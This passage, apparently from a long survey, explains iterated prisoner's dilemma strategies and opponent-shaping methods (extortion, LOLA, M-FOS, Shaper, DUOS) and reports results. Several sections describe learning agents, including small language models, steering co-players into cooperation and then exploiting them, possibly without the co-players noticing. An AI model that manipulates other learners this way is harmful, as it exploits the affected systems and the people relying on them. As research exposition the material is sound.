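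No strategy earns Y more on average than constant cooperation, which earns 2.1/11, or about 0.19. If Y always defects, X never cooperates and both earn 0.10. If Y cooperates at random half the time, it earns 0.15 and X earns 0.26. In each of the four outcomes, three times X's payoff plus twice Y's is at most 1.5, and it equals 1.5 only when Y cooperates. X's strategy also ensures that s<sub>X</sub> = 3s<sub>Y</sub> − 0.2. Together, these two constraints limit Y's average to at most 2.1/11, whatever strategy it uses.

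X can take a larger share by raising the factor χ, but with diminishing returns. At χ = 10, a fully cooperative Y earns 0.13 and X earns 0.41. As χ grows without limit, X's payoff approaches 0.43 and Y's falls towards 0.10, where cooperating no longer brings Y any gain. Two extortioners do badly against each other because each tries to gain several times as much as the other, and both equations can hold only if neither gains anything.

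### Why the learner gives in

Even though cooperation is Y's best reply, Y might not find it by small steps. When two learners both always defect, neither can raise its payoff with a small first step, but Y can do so against the extortioner. Suppose Y always defects, except that it occasionally cooperates after mutual defection. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 0.10 in that round. In the next round, Y defects again and X cooperates with probability 0.538. If X cooperates, Y gets 0.40 more than it would from mutual defection, so its average gain is 0.215, which exceeds the 0.10 loss. A learner that accepts only improvements will therefore start to cooperate.

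Press and Dyson simulated learners that climbed from there in ten different ways, and all of them reached the highest payoffs the extortioner's equation allowed. They conjectured that such a path always exists. *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) proves the stronger result that every path on which Y's payoff keeps rising ends at those maximum payoffs. The proof requires that S + T lie between 2P and 2R, and assumes that Y doesn't stop while an improvement remains or slow down so much that it never reaches the maximum.

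This result is strong because X doesn't need to know which improvements Y will try. But it concerns exact long-run payoffs, so a learner that estimates payoffs from a limited number of rounds could misjudge a small gain.

### Extortion, generosity and ordinary reciprocity

A ZD player can be generous by measuring payoffs from R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of from P:

s<sub>X</sub> − R = χ(s<sub>Y</sub> − R).

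Under a generous strategy, χ determines how the players share losses. If Y defects and the payoffs fall below those of mutual cooperation, X loses χ times as much as Y. X never earns more than Y, but Y still does best by cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues' strongly generous strategy, (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364), has χ = 3. When it faces a constant cooperator, both players earn 0.30. When it faces a constant defector, the defector earns 0.22 and the generous player earns 0.07. Chen and Zinger's theorem also covers generous strategies, so a selfish learner facing one ends up producing the largest possible total payoff. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) examined how extortionate and generous strategies fare in evolving populations rather than against a single learner.

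In the donation game, familiar strategies turn out to belong to the same family. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, showed that every reactive strategy there is a ZD strategy. When its reciprocity r = p − q exceeds c/b, the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, with

χ = (b − cr)/(br − c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the slip-prone tit-for-tat player from the earlier example has a factor of 2. The baseline is a payoff of 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Against always-defect, the tit-for-tat player gets 0.02, which is 0.48 below the baseline, and its partner gets 0.26, which is 0.24 below. Its shortfall is therefore twice its partner's.

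The next table compares five fixed strategies in this game. Each pair of payoffs lists the fixed player first.

| Fixed strategy (p, q) | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect (0, 0) | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Extortioner (0.8, 0) | 1.2, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Generous player (1, 0.2) | 1, 1 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 |
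| Always-cooperate (1, 1) | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −1 |

Exploitation means profiting from a partner's cooperation while giving it no reason to continue. Always-defect earns 2 per round from an unconditional cooperator, but a partner that learns will stop cooperating, which ends the profit. An extortioner earns only 1.2 per round from an unconditional cooperator, but can keep earning it because the partner would lose by defecting.

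Punishment lowers a partner's payoff in response to defection. It changes the partner's incentives only if cooperating would have avoided it. Always-defect keeps its partner's payoff low whatever the partner does, so it doesn't discourage defection. A reciprocal player cooperates more after its partner cooperates and less after its partner defects. Extortioners also reciprocate, but unlike tit-for-tat, they cooperate less than a fully cooperative partner does, which gives them the larger share. The partner gains the same amount, 0.6, from cooperating with the generous player as with the extortioner, but the two strategies divide the total very differently.

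### Making extortion unprofitable

An extortioner's success depends on the other player adapting while the extortioner does not. Press and Dyson pointed out that if the other player, Y, believes the extortioner, X, might change its strategy, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. Y can withhold cooperation in the hope that X will lower its demand, but if X never reconsiders, Y only hurts itself.

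Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles by fixing Y's strategy and letting the extortioner choose its extortion factor χ. They looked for "unbending" strategies, against which the extortioner's payoff falls steadily as χ rises and doesn't depend on φ. The extortioner then maximizes its payoff by lowering χ towards 1, an equal split.

Generous ZD strategies are unbending. When an extortioner meets one, each player enforces its own linear equation, and the payoffs settle at the values that satisfy both. The table shows the result in the euro game, with the extortioner's payoff first. The generous player uses (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364).

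| Extortion factor χ | Against always-cooperate | Against the generous player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.25, 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.41, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.11 |

A larger demand raises the extortioner's payoff against always-cooperate but lowers it against the generous player, although the extortioner still earns more than its co-player. Resisting also lowers the generous player's payoff. At χ = 3 it earns 0.15, compared with 0.19 if it cooperated unconditionally. The generous player benefits from resisting only if the extortioner responds by lowering its demand.

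Chen and Fu found that every ZD strategy with a baseline above P is unbending, and so are some strategies outside that family. One is PSO Gambler, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which other researchers had found by computer optimisation. On the euro game's scale, an extortioner with χ = 2 earns 0.20 against it, compared with 0.30 from a fair split. Akin (2013) had described a related class of "good" strategies. If both players use them, each gets the cooperative payoff, and a player that switches to a strategy that pushes the other below that payoff also lowers its own.

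If S + T is less than 2P, one player cooperating alone leaves the pair worse off than mutual defection. Both players' payoffs can then fall below P, and the extortioner's equation puts its own payoff further below P than its co-player's. In such games, win-stay, lose-shift is unbending and earns more than any extortioner it meets. The donation game never meets this condition, because b exceeds c.

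A strategy can be good at resisting extortion but unreliable at teaching a learner to cooperate. Chen and Fu paired fixed unbending strategies with a self-interested learner that could use any reactive strategy in the donation game. ZD strategies with a baseline above P always led the learner to always cooperate after its opponent cooperated, but some other unbending strategies could leave it defecting.

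In one of their examples, with b = 2 and c = 1, a fixed player uses (1, 0.5, 0, 0.125) against a learner that never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with probability p after cooperation. The learner earns 0.40 at p = 0. As p rises, its payoff falls to a minimum of about 0.385 at p = 1/3, then climbs to 1 at p = 1. A learner that starts below 1/3 and takes small steps therefore returns to always defecting, although full cooperation would earn it more than twice as much. To steer such a learner to cooperation, a fixed player has to make each step towards it profitable.

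### Reciprocity when cooperation takes many steps

All these strategies rely on moves labelled C and D, which Markov games don't have. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduces approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent that reciprocates without such labels.

The agent first learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy by playing against copies of itself. Each copy is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs when learning to cooperate, and with only its own payoff when learning to defect. The agent then stops learning and only switches between the two.

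The agent begins by cooperating. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the game many times from that point, half of the time with the partner's actual action and half with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. The difference in the partner's simulated reward estimates how much the partner gained by departing. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. It then goes back to cooperating.

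Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under certain conditions, even a partner with complete knowledge does best by cooperating whenever the agent is in its cooperative phase. The partner must lose more from permanent defection than it could ever gain from a single departure from cooperation. Mutual defection must also be stable for any length of punishment, and there must be only one way to divide the gains from cooperation.

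The amTFT agent was tested in Coins, a game on a 5 × 5 grid. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two cooperative policies averaged 68 points each per game, and two defecting policies averaged 2. A defector paired with an unconditional cooperator scored 109 and left its partner with −56. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 each. A partner that always cooperated with amTFT scored 65, and one that always defected scored 32, so the partner did better by cooperating. But the defector still scored far more than the 2 points it would have averaged against another defector, and amTFT finished on −14. The agent returns to cooperation after every punishment, whatever the partner did in the meantime, so a persistent defector can exploit it again each time.

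It was important that the strategy measured the partner's gain rather than checking whether the partner chose the expected action. The researchers also tried a version that defected permanently as soon as the partner's action differed from the one the agent's own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two such agents averaged only 2 points each, about the same as two defectors, because even a harmless difference in route ended cooperation.

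A fixed defector might miss subtler ways of cheating amTFT, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners in Coins. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Learners paired with a defector also learned to take every coin, but slowly, because the defector left them few coins to practise on. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than a selfish pair. This is direct evidence that a fixed reciprocator can steer a purely self-interested deep reinforcement learner toward cooperation, but it comes from one small game. The researchers tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, where each time a player scores a point the other loses 2, but the training was too unstable.

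### What the fixed player has to know

Tit-for-tat needs only the co-player's last move. A ZD player also needs to know both players' payoffs in all four outcomes, since it calculates its probabilities from them. It needs to know what the co-player is trying to increase, but not how the co-player learns. Many people in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though refusing cost them money.

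A player that commits to a generous ZD strategy from the start resists extortion without having to recognise it. A player that resists only after noticing extortion has a harder task because, as Chen and Fu note, extortion may be hard to detect in a co-player it knows little about.

The amTFT agent requires much more, including a simulator of the game, the partner's reward function and a clear view of the partner's actions. Its designers must also decide in advance which outcome counts as cooperation. Maximizing the total reward is a natural choice in a symmetric game like Coins, but in an asymmetric game the players may disagree about how to divide it.

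The number of learners also matters. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, studied firms that choose how much to produce. They found a ZD strategy that guarantees a firm the average payoff of its rivals. This strategy led to collusion against one learning rival but not against two.

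## Opponent shaping, or acting to change how another agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour or its learning updates for their effect on what a co-player will learn. Extortioners and tit-for-tat players settle on a strategy before the game starts, and a learner then adjusts to it. A shaper can change its strategy during play, so it can reward a learner's cooperation early on and exploit it later. Most shapers pursue only their own payoff, as self-interested learners do, but they take into account how their behaviour will change the co-player's.

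### The extra term in LOLA

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner calculates how its payoff would change if it altered its own strategy while the co-player's stayed the same. A LOLA learner calculates what its payoff would be after the co-player's next learning step.

Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the parameters of the LOLA learner's strategy and the co-player's, and let V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> be their long-run payoffs. If the co-player is a self-interested gradient learner with learning rate η, its next step is

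Δθ<sub>2</sub> = η ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>.

For a small step, the LOLA learner's payoff afterwards is approximately

V<sub>1</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub> · ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>.

The LOLA learner can influence Δθ<sub>2</sub>, because its own strategy determines which changes pay for the co-player. It therefore updates its parameters in the direction

∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> + η (∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>)(∂²V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>∂θ<sub>2</sub>).

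The part before the plus sign is the ordinary gradient, and the rest is the shaping term. The shaping term multiplies how much the LOLA learner gains from a change in the co-player's strategy by how much the learner affects the co-player's incentive to make that change.

Take the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The co-player cooperates in a share y of rounds, whatever happened before, and learns only by adjusting y. The LOLA learner cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and q after it defects. The payoffs are

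V<sub>1</sub> = 2y − [q + (p − q)y]

V<sub>2</sub> = 2[q + (p − q)y] − y.

Suppose y, p and q all start at 0.5. Raising p makes the LOLA learner cooperate more often after the co-player cooperates, which happens in half of all rounds, so the ordinary gradient on p is −0.5. The gradient on q is also −0.5, so an ordinary learner would lower both and move towards always defecting.

The shaping term changes this. For each unit increase in y, the LOLA learner gains 2 − (p − q), which is 2 at the start. The co-player's incentive to raise y is 2(p − q) − 1, which starts at −1, so the co-player is about to cooperate less. Each unit increase in p raises that incentive by 2, and each unit increase in q lowers it by 2.

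| | Effect on p | Effect on q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaping term | 2 × 2 × η = 4η | 2 × (−2) × η = −4η |
| Total | −0.5 + 4η | −0.5 − 4η |

The LOLA learner always lowers q. If the co-player's learning rate η is above 1/8, it also raises p, and so moves towards tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0). If η is below 1/8, the co-player's learning step is too small to make up for what the LOLA learner loses by rewarding it, so p falls too. But q falls faster, so the LOLA learner still becomes more reciprocal.

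*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) explicitly distinguishes shaping a learning step from anticipating it. A learner that only anticipates would predict that y will fall by η and then choose the best change for the new value. Its gradient on p would be −0.5 + η, because it would have slightly fewer acts of cooperation to reward. It would ignore its own ability to make y rise. LOLA leaves out the effect of anticipation, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it.

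Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one strategies. Their payoffs are each 2 lower than those in the donation game above, so the scores here have 2 added. Two LOLA learners averaged 0.94 each, and two self-interested gradient learners averaged 0.02. LOLA learners ended up with tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for the self-interested learners. The LOLA figure fell to 66% when the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games.

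Pairing one LOLA learner with a self-interested learner also improved the outcome for both. LOLA earned 0.72 and its partner 0.46, whereas two self-interested learners earned almost nothing.

### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and has to know how the co-player learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption about the co-player is wrong unless the co-player is a self-interested gradient learner.

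*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions. Its method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a larger game in which each step is a complete episode of the ordinary game. M-FOS chooses a strategy for each episode and receives the episode's payoff as its reward. The co-player then updates its strategy before the next episode. M-FOS learns by trial and error over many of these courses of learning, each 100 updates long in the matrix games. It can therefore learn to accept a loss in early episodes if the co-player's later behaviour more than makes up for it.

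On the donation-game scale, M-FOS averaged 1.49 against a self-interested gradient learner. The learner averaged −0.14, though it could have guaranteed itself at least 0 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and outright defection.

A fixed extortioner can't push a partner that low in this game, since neither player's long-run payoff can fall below 0. M-FOS could do so because the learner improved its strategy gradually, and M-FOS changed its own strategy before the learner had adapted to it. Lu and colleagues also tried a co-player that saw M-FOS's next strategy and worked out a near-optimal reply before each episode. Against this co-player, M-FOS earned 1.29 with a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion.

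M-FOS could exploit LOLA too, earning 1.27 while LOLA earned −0.09, but only when trained with an evolutionary search. With a policy-gradient method, both players earned about 1.

In the matrix games, M-FOS could read the co-player's strategy after every episode. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, Shaper, is a single neural network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Memory within an episode lets it retaliate, and memory across episodes lets it track the co-player's learning. The researchers tested the memory across episodes with a co-player that stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper earned 0.75 without this memory and 1.2 with it. With the memory, Shaper detected that the co-player's strategy had stopped changing and switched to exploiting it.

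Against a self-interested agent that kept learning, Shaper earned 1.9 and the other agent earned −0.8. These payoffs are close to the 2 and −1 that result from defecting against a partner that always cooperates.

The outcome was very different in a larger game, where players moved around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two players met, they played a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the mix of coins each had collected set its probability of cooperating. Two self-interested learners averaged a reward of 5.6 each per episode. When one learner played with Shaper instead, Shaper averaged 22.4 and the learner 21.5. Shaper had learned to pick up almost all the coins early in the learner's training, especially the defect coins. That left the learner mostly cooperate coins, and it earned rewards by using them and so learned to keep collecting them.

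### Shaping through the co-player's values

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) shapes a co-player with less computation, without simulating the co-player's learning steps or training over many episodes of its learning. It assumes that the co-player favours actions with high action values, choosing action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp Q<sub>2</sub>(s, a). The shaper can change those values by reciprocating, which makes cooperation more valuable to the co-player and defection less so. LOQA learned a strategy similar to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

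Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed from LOQA, turns this idea into a simple correction to policy-gradient learning. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average return from the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with positive advantages more likely. In Advantage Alignment, agent 1 replaces its own advantage at time t, A<sub>1</sub>(t), with

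A<sub>1</sub>(t) + βγ [Σ<sub>k<t</sub> γ<sup>t−k</sup> A<sub>1</sub>(k)] A<sub>2</sub>(t).

- **A<sub>1</sub>(t)** is the ordinary, self-interested part.
- **The sum in brackets** adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if play has recently gone better than expected for agent 1.
- **A<sub>2</sub>(t)** is agent 2's advantage from the current moves, so it is positive if they are good for agent 2.
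- **β** sets the strength of the shaping, and **γ** is the discount factor.

When the sum is positive, agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that help agent 2, and when it is negative, actions that hurt agent 2.

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the current action, helping, has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was +1 in the previous round, its corrected advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31, so it becomes more likely to help even though helping lowers its own expected return. If the earlier advantage was −1, the corrected advantage is −1.31 and agent 1 becomes less likely to help.

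Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA also rely on products of the two agents' advantages, and that the extra term averages to zero at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore neither disturbs a cooperative equilibrium nor moves two agents that always defect towards cooperation.

Advantage Alignment works in games with more than two players, where the formula adds a shaping term for each co-player. In one such game, seven agents harvested apples that grew back only near other apples. Five were copies of an Advantage Alignment agent, and the other two overharvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained as an exploiter scores 1, the copies scored 1.63 and the best competing method scored 0.94. The researchers tested the best of ten trained agents, so a typical training run may do worse.

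*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. At the simulation's default settings, even strong incentives for green investment hardly changed the outcome, so the researchers made this spending 70 times as effective to create a social dilemma. Advantage Alignment agents then produced more total wealth than ordinary policy-gradient learners while spending less on reducing climate risk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method to train language models.

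### The Coin Game

Beyond matrix games, researchers usually test shaping on the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich called Coins. When one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Most shaping studies use a 3 × 3 grid, often with edges that wrap around. Scores from different studies aren't always comparable, because some versions have one coin at a time and others two, and Duque and colleagues set the penalty at 3.

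In Foerster and colleagues' version of the Coin Game, self-interested learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour, or about 60% when LOLA had to infer the co-player's strategy from its moves. Two LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step, close to the 0.35 of two unconditional cooperators, and a LOQA agent lost only 0.05 per step against a constant defector. LOQA trained in two hours, compared with eight for POLA, a refinement of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022).

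One weakness Khan and colleagues found in the Coin Game is that the positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected, so an agent without memory can still punish defection. The Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method with no memory, did about as well there as Shaper.

Trained shapers could also collect every coin before a beginner reached any. The beginner then had little chance to learn, and researchers could mistake its low score for evidence of shaping. Khan and colleagues recommend checking whether a beginner can still learn against a skilled player that isn't a shaper.

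### What a shaper must know

A shaper is less useful in practice if it needs information that a real co-player would keep private. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a shaper designed to avoid this problem. The table compares what each method needs to know about its co-player.

| Method | During training | During play |
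|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Strategy (exact or inferred from moves), payoffs and learning rule | The same, because LOLA learns as it plays |
| M-FOS | Simulated learners to practise on | The last strategy in matrix games; only the game and both players' rewards in the Coin Game |
| Shaper | Simulated learners to practise on | Only what it observes in the game |
| LOQA | Rewards, to estimate action values | Only what it observes, once its policy is fixed |
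| Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate advantages | Only what it observes, once its policy is fixed |
| DUOS | Strategies of simulated co-players, to calculate payoffs exactly | Only the moves it observes |

Methods that need little information during play therefore still need a lot during training. How well Shaper and DUOS work also depends on how closely the simulated learners resemble the agents encountered in actual play.

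### The DUOS tournament

Researchers derived the update rules of LOLA and Advantage Alignment mathematically. In DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), a neural network instead learns the update rule, which then trains a separate memory-one strategy.

The players meet in matches of 20 rounds. After each match, the rule takes as input DUOS's own payoff table and a summary of play in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The summary covers how often each situation arose, how often the co-player cooperated, and DUOS's probability of cooperating and average reward. The rule then raises or lowers DUOS's probability of cooperating in each situation.

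Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximize DUOS's payoff over entire simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random strategy. At first, copies of DUOS made up 40% of the co-players, self-interested gradient learners another 40%, and near-constant cooperators and defectors the rest. The researchers then added co-players they had trained to exploit the rule. This made DUOS much harder to exploit in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, but had no clear effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

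When two copies played each other in training, each received credit for the average of their payoffs, which directly encouraged them to cooperate.

The tournament covered five games. In the matrix games, each pairing lasted 50 matches, and the researchers repeated it at least 128 times. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Besides the methods above, the entrants included M-FOS-H, which sees past moves instead of strategies; COALA-PG, which learns to shape from its own history of play; and Reciprocator, which gives itself extra reward for responding in kind to a co-player's good or bad influence. LOLA and POLA had to infer their co-players' strategies from their moves. The scores are average rewards per round, or per step in the Coin Game, and exclude games between copies of the same agent.

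| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.05 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.19 |
| Self-interested learner | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.29 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 | – |
| POLA | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 | – |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
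| Reciprocator | 1.64 | – | 1.56 | 2.76 | −0.56 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | – | – | – | – |

Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best method in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. Among the four methods that played every game, DUOS had the highest average at 0.82, followed by Shaper at 0.71, M-FOS at 0.61 and the self-interested learner at 0.39.

DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. It earned far more than the self-interested learner, but it would have won without that pairing. Without the games against the self-interested learner, DUOS would have averaged 1.93 and LOLA, the runner-up, 1.83.

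DUOS applied the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and the stag hunt. The rule carried over to both games but scored lower than rules trained on them.

In the Coin Game, DUOS used a simpler rule that could only scale or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient update. It learned to leave the update almost unchanged, so its third place there isn't evidence of shaping.

The researchers tried to reproduce each method's published results before entering it in the tournament. Advantage Alignment failed in all six attempts. LOQA succeeded in one of three attempts with the settings in its paper and in none of three with its released code. Neither took part, so the tournament doesn't show whether DUOS outperforms them. The failures also cast some doubt on the reports that both methods reliably learn tit-for-tat. But Advantage Alignment had no released code for this experiment, so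 the researchers wrote their own version, which may have differed from the original.

Some of the included methods also had problems. Shaper fell slightly short of the researchers' target in the prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator worked with its released code but not with the formula in its paper. COALA-PG had no released code, and the researchers' reconstruction passed only one of two checks.

### How DUOS changed a learner's behaviour

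In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and the self-interested learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS received an average payoff of 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection.

DUOS might have achieved this in two ways. Its final strategy might have made cooperation worthwhile for the learner, as a fixed extortioner's strategy does. Or DUOS might have used its earlier strategies to train the learner to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation.

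Lee and colleagues ran the same lifetimes again with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match. The learner's starting strategy and learning method were unchanged. In the last match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's reward was 1.37, down from 4.39 in the original run. The final strategy alone gave the learner too little reason to cooperate, so its cooperation in the original run must have come from the way DUOS's strategy changed over time. The test doesn't show which of the earlier strategies mattered.

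Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds over the whole lifetime and 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs also learned to cooperate with each other, so cooperation didn't require identical rules.

### Cooperation and manipulation

The LOLA formula shows why shaping can produce both cooperation and exploitation. It uses the co-player's payoff only to predict what the co-player will learn. The shaper rewards cooperation when doing so raises its own payoff, and has no reason to leave the co-player a fair share.

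In the worked example, the LOLA learner initially moves towards tit-for-tat. Suppose it gets there and the co-player cooperates in nearly every round. The ordinary gradient on p is now about −1, because the LOLA learner has to reward cooperation almost every time, and the shaping term has shrunk to 2η. Unless η is above 1/2, the LOLA learner starts to lower p, keeping more of the gains for itself. The co-player still does best by cooperating as long as p − q stays above 1/2, so the LOLA learner has become an extortioner.

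The next table shows results, on the donation-game scale, from studies in which a single shaper played the prisoner's dilemma against a self-interested gradient learner. The studies used different learning algorithms and game lengths, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Pair | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 |
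| LOLA and a learner | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| M-FOS and a learner | 1.49 | −0.14 | 1.35 |
| Shaper and a learner | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Mutual cooperation, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three shapers raised the combined payoff well above its level under mutual defection, so one agent can make the outcome more efficient even if its partner remains self-interested. But only LOLA left the learner better off. The other two methods, which planned further ahead, increased their own payoff by more than the combined payoff rose, so the learner did worse than under mutual defection.

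Shaping doesn't always raise the players' combined payoff, either. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA against a self-interested learner in a version of Chicken where both players get 0 if they swerve and lose 100 if they crash. LOLA soon learned to drive straight ahead, and the other learner swerved. LOLA averaged 0.94 and the other learner −0.97, so LOLA gained about as much as the other learner lost. When two LOLA learners play each other, both drive straight ahead and crash.

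A shaper's co-players in training also influence whether it learns to exploit or reciprocate. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS usually learns to exploit when it trains against self-interested learners and to reciprocate when it trains against other M-FOS agents. DUOS, which trained against both kinds of co-player, learned both behaviours.

Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and other systems that learn from real-world data. Such a system might not notice that another agent was shaping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners that M-FOS and DUOS exploited improved at each step against the strategy they had just faced, but still ended up worse off than if they had always defected.

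## What happens when both agents try to shape each other

Two fixed extortioners gain nothing from each other, but shapers that keep learning can do better. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that extortion can be a step towards cooperation. A learner that adapts to its partner can be extorted, so a shaper that meets such learners has a reason to extort them instead of defecting. When two extortioners train against each other, each can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. A population of self-interested learners and shapers therefore pushes each shaper away from both defection and extortion.

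### Why a defector starts to reward cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first trained shapers against self-interested learners in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Both sides used memory-one strategies, and the shapers could calculate exactly how a change in their own strategy would affect the learners' later behaviour. Even shapers that started by always defecting learned to extort, and their final strategies closely matched the zero-determinant formula.

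The researchers also calculated which changes would benefit a shaper that always defects. The only beneficial change is to cooperate more often after a round in which the shaper defected and its partner cooperated. Self-interested learners start with random strategies, so they sometimes cooperate, and the shaper can reward them for it. A shaper that meets only other constant defectors has no cooperation to reward, so it has no reason to change.

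Language models can shape other learners and be shaped themselves. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two self-interested learners ended up defecting against each other, whereas a shaper steered its co-player into behaviour the shaper could exploit.

### Why two extortioners give way

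The (0.8, 0) extortioner from the earlier table reciprocates strongly enough that its partner gains by cooperating, even if the partner is an extortioner too. The table below follows two such players, X and Y, as they take turns changing one probability.

| X's strategy (p, q) | Y's strategy (p, q) | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0) | 0.14 | 0.27 |
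| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |

Every change raises the payoff of the player that makes it. Neither player has to look ahead or care about the other's payoff. Ordinary self-interested learning is enough, provided both start with strategies that reciprocate strongly.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Shapers that had learned to extort self-interested learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. In a mixed population, shapers learned to cooperate with each other even if they started by always defecting, but in a population of shapers alone, they stayed in mutual defection.

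This account also explains why LOLA can succeed or fail. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player as a self-interested learner that starts from the co-player's current strategy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still resembles the real co-player, so the LOLA agent faces both pressures at once. After 20 steps, the learner differs greatly from the real co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains. Two LOLA agents trained with 20 steps earned little, but they had not learned to defect unconditionally. When the researchers froze one agent's strategy and trained a new self-interested learner against it, the frozen agent extorted the learner into cooperating. Adding the ordinary gradient improved the LOLA agents' payoffs.

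### Learning-aware policy gradients

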